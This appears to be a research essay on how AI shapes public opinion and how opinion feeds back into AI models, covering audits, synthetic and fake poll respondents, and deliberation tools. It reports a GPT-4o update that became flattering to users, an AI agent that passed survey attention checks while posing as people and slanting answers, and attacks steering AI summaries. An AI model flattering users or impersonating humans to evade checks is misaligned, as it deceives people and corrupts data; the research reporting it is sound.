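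People are most widely exposed to AI through the ranking of posts and videos. According to the Reuters Institute, more people now get news from social media and video networks than from television or news organisations' own sites. In AP-NORC's poll, 42% of Americans got information about the government from social media at least daily, nearly four times the share for chatbots. So if AI already shapes public knowledge on a large scale, it probably does so mainly by determining which human posts and videos people see.

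The best evidence on how much AI summaries reduce clicks on ordinary search results comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In the study, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results without the overview and 0.38 with it, a fall of 38%. In a later summary of the research, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8% and added that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks. People whose overviews were removed rated their searches as highly as people who still saw them.

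The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and the result covers every kind of site, so the effect on news sites could be larger or smaller. The result still matters for competition between sources because fewer people open rival accounts, even though those accounts remain on the page.

Lost clicks also cost publishers money, which could reduce new human reporting. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. Google didn't launch AI Overviews in the United States until May 2024, so they can't explain the whole fall.

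### Errors and partisan sources

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest audit until then of chatbots' news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The journalists were probably strict, since their employers compete with chatbots for readers. The systems they tested were also from mid-2025, and chatbots' answers were already improving. In the BBC's part of the test, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in a few months.

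Later audits suggest that factual errors have become a smaller problem than the choice of sources. States United, an American group that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting in six states, collected in autumn 2025 and the following winter. Accuracy was improving, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of answers and Google's AI in 55.6%. Wikipedia supplied more than 12% of all cited links in 2026 and was the main source on candidates. Answers about candidates were often incomplete, partly because the systems relied on older material, a mild case of Wihbey's epistemic anachronism.

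Before the midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots with questions based on stories from 12 partisan websites that pose as local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reports that the chatbots cited these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, perhaps because the left-leaning sites publish much more.

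The 48.2% figure doesn't measure the rate for ordinary political questions, because NewsGuard chose subjects that the partisan sites had covered. Those sites may have been nearly the only ones to cover many of the local subjects. The finding is more worrying for places that have lost their newspapers, where publishing often is enough for a party's supporters to supply most of what a chatbot finds.

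### Slant in answers and edits

Users notice a political slant too. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But if the evidence on a question favours one side, even an accurate answer will look slanted to some readers.

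Tilted editing is harder for users to notice. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told models to improve posts without changing their meaning, the Gemma model from their simulations still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts on every topic they tried. Their main analysis excluded edits that moved a post to the opposite side, since the writer would probably reject them, so the shifts they measured are ones a writer might well accept. LinkedIn offered a similar tool for more than two years before withdrawing it.

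A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately (0.41) with how its edits shifted other people's posts. When asked directly, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism, but their edits tended to make posts about it less favourable. An audit that only asks chatbots for their views could miss how they change what people write.

The same researchers rebuilt X's "Explain this post" feature, which has Grok supply background on a post, from instructions xAI published. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims agreed with it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated tests of the same posts, the rate of agreement was 24 percentage points higher for posts opposing abortion, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38.

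They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. One guideline asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The test used a small set of old posts, a copy of the feature and an AI judge, so the exact figures may not hold for what X's users see. But it shows that a company can tilt explanations of a contested subject by adding one sentence to a model's instructions, without retraining the model.

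Such a sentence acts like the fixed offset in the worked case with retraining, but it is much easier to remove than a bias learned from billions of pages of training text.

### How developers measure neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some loaded, and used a model to check the answers for faults such as presenting only one side or stating political opinions as the chatbot's own. It reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of political bias.

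That is a percentage of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If, for example, 2% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 0.5% of the political ones. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that OpenAI reported in mid-2025, 0.01% would be 250,000 answers a day.

Anthropic gave AI models pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and had a model judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Its own Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The companies have since replaced most of these models.

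Both methods help find obvious favouritism, and Anthropic released its test so others could run it. But the developers chose the questions, and AI models did the grading, possibly with the same blind spots. A chatbot could also write equally good essays for both sides and still omit an inconvenient fact whenever somebody asks a plain question. Neither test covers the partisan sources that NewsGuard found or the edits that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured.

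### Web text and the next model

Web text is probably the largest and slowest route by which public opinion returns to AI. Developers stop collecting text months before they release a model. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, but its knowledge ended around September 2024. An argument about a school tax that someone posted in October 2024 couldn't have affected the model's original training.

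Much new web text comes from AI. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published online between 2020 and May 2025 and classified about half of the newest ones as mainly AI-written, a share that had stopped rising by then. In a separate check, 86% of the articles in Google's results were human-written, so AI articles seem to have far fewer readers than their number suggests. Jenna Russell and colleagues used a different detector on 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and found that about 9% were at least partly AI-generated. Opinion pieces in three leading national papers were over six times as likely to contain AI text as news stories in the same papers.

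Detectors make mistakes, and they can't distinguish text in which AI changed the writer's argument from text in which it only fixed the grammar. These figures measure how much AI text could return to public knowledge, but they provide little evidence of how much opinion that text would carry.

AI's language can also return to public knowledge through people's own speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed more than 700,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use words it uses often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more than earlier trends predicted. Some may have been reading AI-written scripts, but that is less likely in unscripted podcasts. Developers who train on transcripts of these recordings would count the words as human. Saying "delve" instead of "explore" doesn't change anyone's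 political views, but the finding shows that AI's habits can spread through a population with few traces of their origin, which would make them hard to filter out.

Unedited and older text may considerably dilute the effect of AI edits. As an invented example, suppose AI tools edit a quarter of new posts about a tax, and each edit makes a post 2 points more favourable. The average new post then becomes 0.5 points more favourable. If new posts make up a fifth of the next model's training text on that tax, the average of that text shifts by only 0.1 points, a twentieth of the effect of each edit. Training might amplify this shift or reduce it further. Older text limits the shift, and this limit weakens only as new text accumulates.

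### What governments can add to the training text

The best evidence that training on political text changes a model's political answers comes from research on propaganda. Hannah Waight and colleagues found large amounts of material from China's state-coordinated media in open collections of Chinese-language training text. Commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests they had trained on it. When the researchers trained an open model further on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English.

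The extra training matters most because it separates the effect of propaganda from other differences between Chinese and English text. It shows that political content on the web can return as political content in AI answers. But the state wrote this material deliberately and in enormous quantity, and AI didn't have to change anyone's mind first. Text written by ordinary people whose views have shifted slightly would have a much smaller effect.

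### Ratings and conversations

Users' ratings can reach a model faster than web text. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o based partly on a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said the new signal had probably weakened another signal that had limited flattery. This is a documented case of the public's reactions changing a widely used model, although the change reflected a taste for agreement rather than a political preference.

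Older evidence suggests that tuning can change whose politics a model reflects. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. Models tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to the views of liberal, educated and well-off people than untuned models did. One tuned OpenAI model gave answers that approved of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which no group of real people would do. The raters' opinions or the companies' instructions to them may have caused this, but the study couldn't separate the two.

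Conversations with AI are another possible source. OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and since 2025 Anthropic has asked consumers whether it may train on theirs. Neither company publishes how many political conversations it uses or how much they affect a model. Developers can also use a conversation without copying the opinions in it, for instance to learn which answers people found confusing. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and the delay could range from weeks to a year or more.

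### Live search

Live search is the fastest way for newly published text to reach AI answers. In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a made-up article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating his claim. It helped that hardly anything else on the web contradicted him.

This route also avoids most of the dilution, because an answer may draw on only a few pages. Many of these come from sites where ordinary people write or edit. According to Fortune (2025), Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the links in Google's AI Overviews, while news organisations supplied about 5%. If residents repeat on Reddit what a chatbot told them about a tax, their thread could become a source for another resident's answer by the end of the week. Each step in this loop is plausible,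 but no study has traced an actual example through it.

Tests of how often chatbots repeat propaganda from websites have produced conflicting results. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in about a third of its tests. Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found false claims in only 5% of answers and links to the network in 8%. It concluded that chatbots mostly cite such sites when reliable ones haven't covered the subject. Both results fit that explanation, since NewsGuard had asked about claims the network was spreading. If that is right, the remedy is more good reporting on neglected subjects, which is harder to pay for as publishers lose traffic.

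A page's influence through live search also disappears more easily than its influence through training. If the page goes offline or drops in the search rankings, the AI no longer uses it in its next answer.

### Model collapse

Researchers have closely studied what happens when AI output returns as training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models degrade if each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, an effect they called model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and by the ninth generation a model given a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

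Rare material disappears first because a small sample can miss it entirely. If 1% of texts express some view and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains it (0.99 to the power of 100). Later generations of models then cannot recover the view. With a million texts, the chance of missing it is practically zero. Sampling alone therefore poses little danger to a minority opinion on the real web, and tuning that favours the most popular answer is a greater threat.

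The degradation was also much milder when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then tested what happens when developers keep all the earlier text and add to it, which is closer to real practice. In a simple statistical model, they proved that if each generation replaces the old data, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's. If developers accumulate data instead, the latest batch is a smaller and smaller share of the total, and the error is at most

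1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first generation's. This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. Developers can also filter out bad text, and for mathematics or computer code they can check the answers.

This is a convincing reply to the prediction that AI will ruin itself by training on its own output, and the much stronger models of 2026 are consistent with it. It is a weaker reply to the worry that AI-shaped text could shift public preferences. A filter that catches obvious errors, such as jackrabbits appearing in a passage on architecture, will let through a fluent post that is slightly more favorable to a pipeline than its author was, and there is no right answer to check such a post against.

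### Returned text and returned preferences

No published study has shown AI changing people's political preferences and those preferences then reaching a later model. Evidence that AI-written articles are common doesn't show this, because an article can be published without changing any reader's mind. Yakura and colleagues come closer, since they measured a change in people, but the change was in vocabulary. Waight and colleagues measured a change in AI models' political answers, but the opinions came from a government rather than from people AI had influenced.

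People may also write less in public as they use AI more. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that visits and questions fell at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, after ChatGPT appeared, especially on subjects that ChatGPT handled well. Activity in programmers' groups on Reddit did not fall in the same way, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. If political discussion declined as Stack Overflow did, fewer AI-influenced opinions would return to AI through the web, but there would also be fewer independent opinions to correct them. Political discussion seems more likely to hold up as the Reddit groups did, because people who argue about politics are seldom just looking for an answer.

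## How changed opinions reach polls, votes and officials

A change in public opinion has political effects only if some institution registers it. It can change an election by changing which side has a majority or who turns out to vote. Between elections, polls, letters and public consultations can convey it to officials and change what they think the public wants. Most small changes in opinion have no political effect, though a few produce large results.

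### What a two-point shift can do

Suppose a ballot measure has 49% support, and AI persuades two voters in every hundred to switch from no to yes. The measure now passes with 51%. A measure with 40% support would still fail after the same shift.

| Yes–no before | What changes, per 100 voters | Yes–no after | Does the result change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49–51 | 2 switch to yes | 51–49 | Yes |
| 40–60 | 2 switch to yes | 42–58 | No |
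| 49–51 | 2 switch to yes, 2 others switch to no | 49–51 | No |
| 49–51 | 3 opponents stay at home | 49–48 | Yes |

Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union ended 51.9 to 48.1, so a shift of two percentage points of the vote from Leave to Remain would have reversed it. The 1975 referendum on staying in the European Community ended 67 to 33, and even a 16-point shift would not have changed the outcome. The persuasion experiments, however, mostly measured shifts on attitude scales rather than in votes, and a shift in attitudes may change many votes or hardly any.

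Opposite shifts in the vote can cancel out nationally and still change who governs. For example, a party might have 49% of the vote in one district and 60% in another of equal size. If it gains two points in the first and loses two in the second, its total vote stays the same, but it wins both seats instead of one.

Most contests aren't close enough for a small shift in opinion to change the winner. But it is hard to know in advance which shifts will matter, and if a slant affects every contest in a country at once, some of those contests will probably be close.

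### Polls without people

Polling is the third of Wihbey's domains, and his example shows how a mistaken estimate of public opinion could become accurate. A pollster blends AI simulations of voters with real polling data. The results, which are widely covered, suggest that a new challenger has little support. Journalists then give the challenger less attention, and voters take more interest in the incumbent. Wihbey says the feedback then sustains itself, presumably because the next poll of real people would show the incumbent further ahead.

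He relied partly on an experiment by Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), who had ChatGPT answer American survey questions as different kinds of people would. Its answers matched human ones well when broken down by ideology, with correlations typically above 0.85, but it was much worse at predicting differences by age, race and gender. It also failed on American involvement in the war in Ukraine, an issue that arose after its training data ended. Real liberals generally supported involvement, but according to Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling*, the simulated ones mostly opposed it and compared it to the Iraq war.

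Unlike GPT-3.5, later models know about Ukraine, but synthetic respondents, the AI-generated stand-ins for human survey participants, still do worst on unfamiliar subjects. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns), a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump. Its error reached 12.8 points on some questions that were new or had attracted less attention, and newer models and more data didn't help.

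These errors can be compared with the sampling error of a random poll. When n people answer an evenly split question, the typical error is about 50/√n percentage points, so an error of 2.1 points is typical of a poll of about 570 people, and an error of 12.8 points is typical of a poll of 15. *Synthetic social data* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which the answers of six models differed from human averages on most questions and even small human samples were more accurate.

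National totals can also hide large errors about particular groups. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes an earlier test in which synthetic answers to familiar political questions were within four points of the national figure. Subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups. A campaign that used such data to decide which voters to listen to would make worse mistakes than the national accuracy suggests.

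Both of these reports come from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. But the Pew Research Center's September 2026 test had similar results. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Glickman and Sharot's program similarly turned a slight human tendency into an almost uniform answer.

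Some results are better. Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared 189,696 synthetic profiles with a Chilean survey. Accuracy exceeded 90% on questions about trust but varied widely between questions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies to train models to predict their other choices. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that everyone agrees with their own side's candidate. Adding them to a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. Using AI in this way to fill gaps in what real people have said is much safer than using it to replace them.

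The 2026 midterms tested synthetic polls on results that nobody knew beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares them with same-day polling averages in 14 races. The root-mean-square error (which gives extra weight to large misses) on the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 points for polling averages. That gap is modest, and human polls also performed poorly that year.

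The first step of Wihbey's scenario is plausible because synthetic respondents fail on subjects like a little-known challenger. The later steps depend on editors and voters taking the resulting numbers seriously. If politicians took them seriously, the loop could work without changing anyone's mind, because the model would directly supply what they treat as the public's preferences.

### Fake people in real polls

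AI agents can also answer surveys while posing as people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. The agent also favoured one party when instructed to, while still reporting a believable mix of party loyalties.

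He then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The number is small because the polls were close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 fake answers would reverse it. But such a lead is well within the margin of error, so a careful reader would call the race a tie with or without the fake answers. Polls on obscure policies are probably a better target, since there may be no other polls to compare them with.

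Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than joining a managed panel, building up a believable history there and escaping notice over many surveys. They also point out that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't reproduce the test. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, also with authors from Prolific, which found that chatbots were not yet doing so. An outside specialist called the study rigorous.

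People are still a large part of the problem of bogus survey responses. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation in which apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries answering surveys for money. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) reports that no single method reliably solves the problem.

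The risk depends heavily on how pollsters recruit people. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could earn $30,000 a month from polls that anyone can join. Pew chooses its own panel members and gives each one account and fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat would earn about $22. A foreign government wouldn't care about the money, but it couldn't easily get its agents onto Pew's panel.

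Before the midterms, Dimock (2026) listed fake respondents and synthetic surveys among the reasons to be cautious about polls (*The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*). Afterwards, Keeter (2026) found that the polls got the election's direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage (*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*). Pollsters made similar errors long before chatbots, so this one is weak evidence of AI fraud.

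### Whether polls change votes

Published polls can influence voters, although the clearest evidence comes from an unusual case. Until 2005, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the result in mainland France. Rebecca Morton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to back the winner. An ordinary poll a month before an election gives voters much less information, so its effect should be much smaller.

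Polls can also affect policy preferences. In a 2014 experiment with 1,125 Americans, David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra found that telling participants how many people supported a policy moved them towards the more popular side. A false poll could therefore shift public opinion slightly towards the result it reported.

The effect on a challenger may be larger where polls decide which candidates the public hears from. From 2000, the US Commission on Presidential Debates admitted only candidates who averaged at least 15% in national polls. If polls underestimated a candidate's support by two points, a candidate with 16% support could be excluded. That exclusion would probably matter more than any wish among voters to join the winning side.

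Chatbots can add their own errors when voters ask them about polls. A project described on snurb.info asked ChatGPT for poll results every day in the last weeks of Germany's 2025 election campaign. The figures were broadly accurate, but on some days they had large errors for some parties, including the conservative CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD.

### Letters and public comments

Officials often misjudge public opinion even without AI. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 and found that those in both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies, probably in part because Republicans had been especially likely to contact their legislators. If such contact has this much influence, someone who can produce many letters can change an official's view of public opinion without changing public opinion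 itself.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would notice that emails were written by AI. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. Legislators replied to the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often. The experiment did not measure votes, but the replies suggest that most legislators took the AI's emails for ordinary letters.

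People can fake public comments in bulk without a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One 19-year-old student sent over 7.7 million of them in favour of the rule, and a campaign funded by broadband companies sent 8.5 million against it. Much of the fake text was repeated or mechanically varied, whereas a language model could have made each comment look like one person's own work.

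Checking identities would only partly solve the problem. Writing a careful comment used to take effort, so officials could treat one as a sign that somebody cared. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials can no longer rely on this sign once AI does the writing, even if a real citizen sends every comment. If the AI also biases the argument, as some writing tools did in experiments, officials get a distorted picture of what citizens think, even though the citizens' own views may not have changed.

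Large numbers of messages can strain public offices, whatever the messages say. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many public-records requests to Maricopa County, Arizona, that staff had to leave election work to find documents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect agencies to respond to large numbers of AI-written submissions with stricter forms or fees, which would favour people with more time and money. Agencies could instead use AI to sort the comments, but then a model's errors would affect who gets heard.

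Better information doesn't reliably correct officials, either. In a 2008 experiment in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent some state legislators poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators voted more in line with their constituents. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators similar data on many issues, only 11% looked at it, and those who did became no more accurate about their constituents' opinions. Officials who ignore polls this often will also miss some that are inaccurate, which limits the harm those polls can do.

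### When leaders choose what the public wants

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models leaders who can change what people want, at a cost, whereas the officials discussed so far have been trying to find out what people want. In each period, a leader prefers one of two policies, needs at least half the public to support it, and gains a benefit H from getting it. The cost of changing public support rises at an increasing rate with the size of the change.

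Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1 and changing the share of supporters by x costs 25x². A leader whose policy has 35% support needs another 15 points, which cost 25 × 0.15², or about 0.56. That is less than H, so persuasion is worth it. With 25% support, the cost would be about 1.56, and a leader who cared only about this period would give up. If AI reduced the coefficient from 25 to 3, gaining those 25 points would cost only about 0.19.

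Leaders in Kunievsky's model don't know which policy they will want next. If 70% of people support a policy and the leader later wants the opposite, the leader has to pay to lower support by 20 points. If the public is split 50–50, the leader can choose either policy without paying for persuasion. Kunievsky proves that a single leader therefore never moves opinion away from an even split, and moves it further towards one when persuasion costs less.

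If a rival will take over next, an evenly split public is also easy for the rival to move, so the first leader may instead prefer to push opinion just far enough that the rival won't find it worthwhile to reverse. With the original costs in a two-period game, this happens at 30% or 70% support, because moving opinion 20 points costs exactly 1. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". As persuasion costs fall, they move outwards, towards greater agreement, until the rival would find it worthwhile to reverse even unanimous opinion. In simulations with many periods and low costs, the public ends up evenly split again.

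The insurance argument depends on leaders' aims changing unpredictably. Many politicians want the same thing, such as lower taxes or more public housing, for their whole careers, so they have little reason to keep the public evenly divided in case they change their minds. In the model, only the leader in power can persuade anyone, which leaves out opposition parties and the press. Opinion in the model also stays where the leader puts it until someone pays to change it, but most of the measured effect of AI persuasion faded within months. If leaders had to keep paying for the same shift, cheap persuasion would be worth less to them than the model implies.

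"Polarization" here also means only an even split, so the model doesn't cover hostility between the two sides. It is relevant to feedback mainly because leaders who benefit from cheap persuasion might also want a say in how AI systems talk about politics.

### What pushes opinion back

Public opinion often moves against government policy. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat that calls for less heat as the room warms up. In his model,

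demand for more of a policy = the level people want − the level they think they have.

When American defence spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further. Similarly, Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, after the Trump administration sharply tightened enforcement.

This slows the loop but doesn't necessarily undo AI's influence. Suppose people want spending of 60 and have 50, so they demand 10 more. If AI raises the level they want to 64, they demand 14 more. Once the government spends 64, demand for more falls to zero, and the 4 that AI added has become policy. The thermostat stops demand from growing without limit, but it doesn't reverse a change in the level people want. It also works only if people know roughly what the government is doing, which they may increasingly learn from AI.

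Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues concluded in 2021 that American opinion on the size of government moves back and forth against the party in power, while opinion on gay rights and women's roles has moved in one direction for decades. A lasting AI influence would meet less resistance on subjects of the second kind.

Party competition could also hide AI's influence on voters. If AI moved voters two points towards one party's position on taxes, the other party could move its own policy two points the same way and win as often as before. Taxes would then change whichever party won, but researchers who looked only at which party won could miss most of the effect.

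Direct experience is harder for software to alter. People who pay for groceries every week will notice rising prices whatever a chatbot tells them. But they still need someone to explain why prices are rising, and partisanship affects even what they say they notice. Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of the American economy have tended to switch places soon after the presidency passes to the other party, before the economy could have changed much.

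### Machines that write the common ground

AI might also improve how officials hear from the public. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, where most of them work. Each person in a small group writes a short paragraph answering a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system picks a winner through a simulated ranked-choice election. People then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts a revision in the same way. A round takes about 15 minutes.

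In experiments published in 2024, participants preferred the AI system's group statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. After participants criticized those statements, the system's revisions gave minority views more than their proportional weight. This might be a good thing, because it gives outnumbered people a better hearing, but the participants hadn't chosen this weighting.

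Such a system could correct some of the problems above, because real people answer its questions, explain their views and can reject the summary. It could give officials more information than a count of letters, and sooner than a citizens' assembly could. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also favour structured platforms on which people vote on statements, because flooding these platforms with text is less effective. They add that the platforms still need to check that voters are real.

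But the Habermas Machine also changes the opinions it summarises. People can choose only among statements that a model has written, so an argument the model expresses poorly may drop out early. Groups were less divided afterwards, which means some people changed their minds, and in a representative British sample different groups moved in the same direction on certain topics. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or the system itself may have pushed them that way. Researchers could test this by giving the same opinions to systems built on different models and checking whether the groups still moved in the same direction.

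The developers also trained later versions of the system on participants' rankings and on the statements participants rated highly. The system could therefore influence opinions, aggregate them and learn from them, with these steps more closely linked than in most of the other research. However, the rankings recorded which wording people preferred, and nobody has shown that later versions learned opinions that earlier ones had changed.

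Officials who relied on such systems would have to guard against manipulation as well. Gudiño-Rosero tested attacks in which a participant's contribution contains text meant to steer the AI's summary. Their success depended on how opinion in the group was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. The dissertation also explores training and screening methods that make the summary harder to steer. Lazar and Manuali advise keeping language models out of formal decisions. A council could follow that advice and still read an AI-written summary, as long as it also had the original comments and made the decision itself.

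### Governments that set rules for political answers

The return link can run through politics only if officials change the output of AI systems. Several governments have tried. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values". In India, a minister objected in February 2024 to an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The government then told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped that demand within two weeks. Google restricted Gemini's answers about the Indian election, though it had announced plans for such limits before the dispute.

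The United States used its power as a customer to influence language models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Companies can comply largely by documenting how they build and test their models and by giving users a way to report problems.

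At the state level, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. OpenAI and Anthropic published their measurements of political bias that autumn. Official pressure may have encouraged them, but the timing is weak evidence of this because both companies also had commercial reasons to look neutral and had worked on bias before.

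These cases show that political decisions can reach AI developers within months, much faster than one would expect from the election cycle. But they document only the last step of the path. There is no evidence in any of them that AI first changed voters' opinions and that those voters then pushed the government to act. The Indian and American officials were reacting to what chatbots had said, and wanted to reverse it.

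If an AI slant in one direction provokes rules that push the other way, the loop gain is negative and the initial shift in opinion shrinks. With a gain of −0.5, for instance, an initial shift of 4 points would settle at 4/(1 + 0.5), or about 2.7. This assumes that officials respond in proportion to the slant. A government that called its own views "neutral" could instead replace one slant with another, and it would be harder to challenge than a company.

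Buying AI can also give developers influence over government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that agencies that build their work around a commercial model take on the values its developer has trained into it, although no voter chose them. A purchasing rule gives elected officials some control over those values. But federal employees are a small share of any large developer's users, so the rule's effect on public opinion depends mostly on whether the company changes the model for everyone or sells the government a separate version.

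## What would confirm or refute the loop

A test of the loop hypothesis must be able to refute it, so we first need to know what rival explanations predict. Suppose a widely used AI model starts describing a proposed school tax a little too favourably and continues for years. Four things could happen.

| Hypothesis | Public support for the tax | Later models' answers about the tax |
|---|---|---|
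| No lasting influence | Rises by 2 points, then falls back although the slant continues | Don't respond to the brief rise |
| One-way influence | Rises by 2 points and stays there | Keep the original slant, whatever the public thinks |
| A loop that settles | Rises by 2 points, then by smaller and smaller steps | Become slightly more favourable with each update, then stop changing |
| A loop that grows | Rises by a larger step after each update, until few people are left to persuade | Become more favourable by a larger step each time |

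Polls alone can't separate the middle two. A rise of 2.5 points could come entirely from the direct effect, or 2 points could come from the direct effect and 0.5 from the loop. Researchers would also have to measure whether the AI changed in response to opinion. Accelerating change wouldn't prove that a loop was growing, either. If the number of people using the model doubled every year, its effect on average opinion would grow even if opinion had no effect on the model, so a fair test would compare only people whose use has stayed level.

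### Results that would count against the loop

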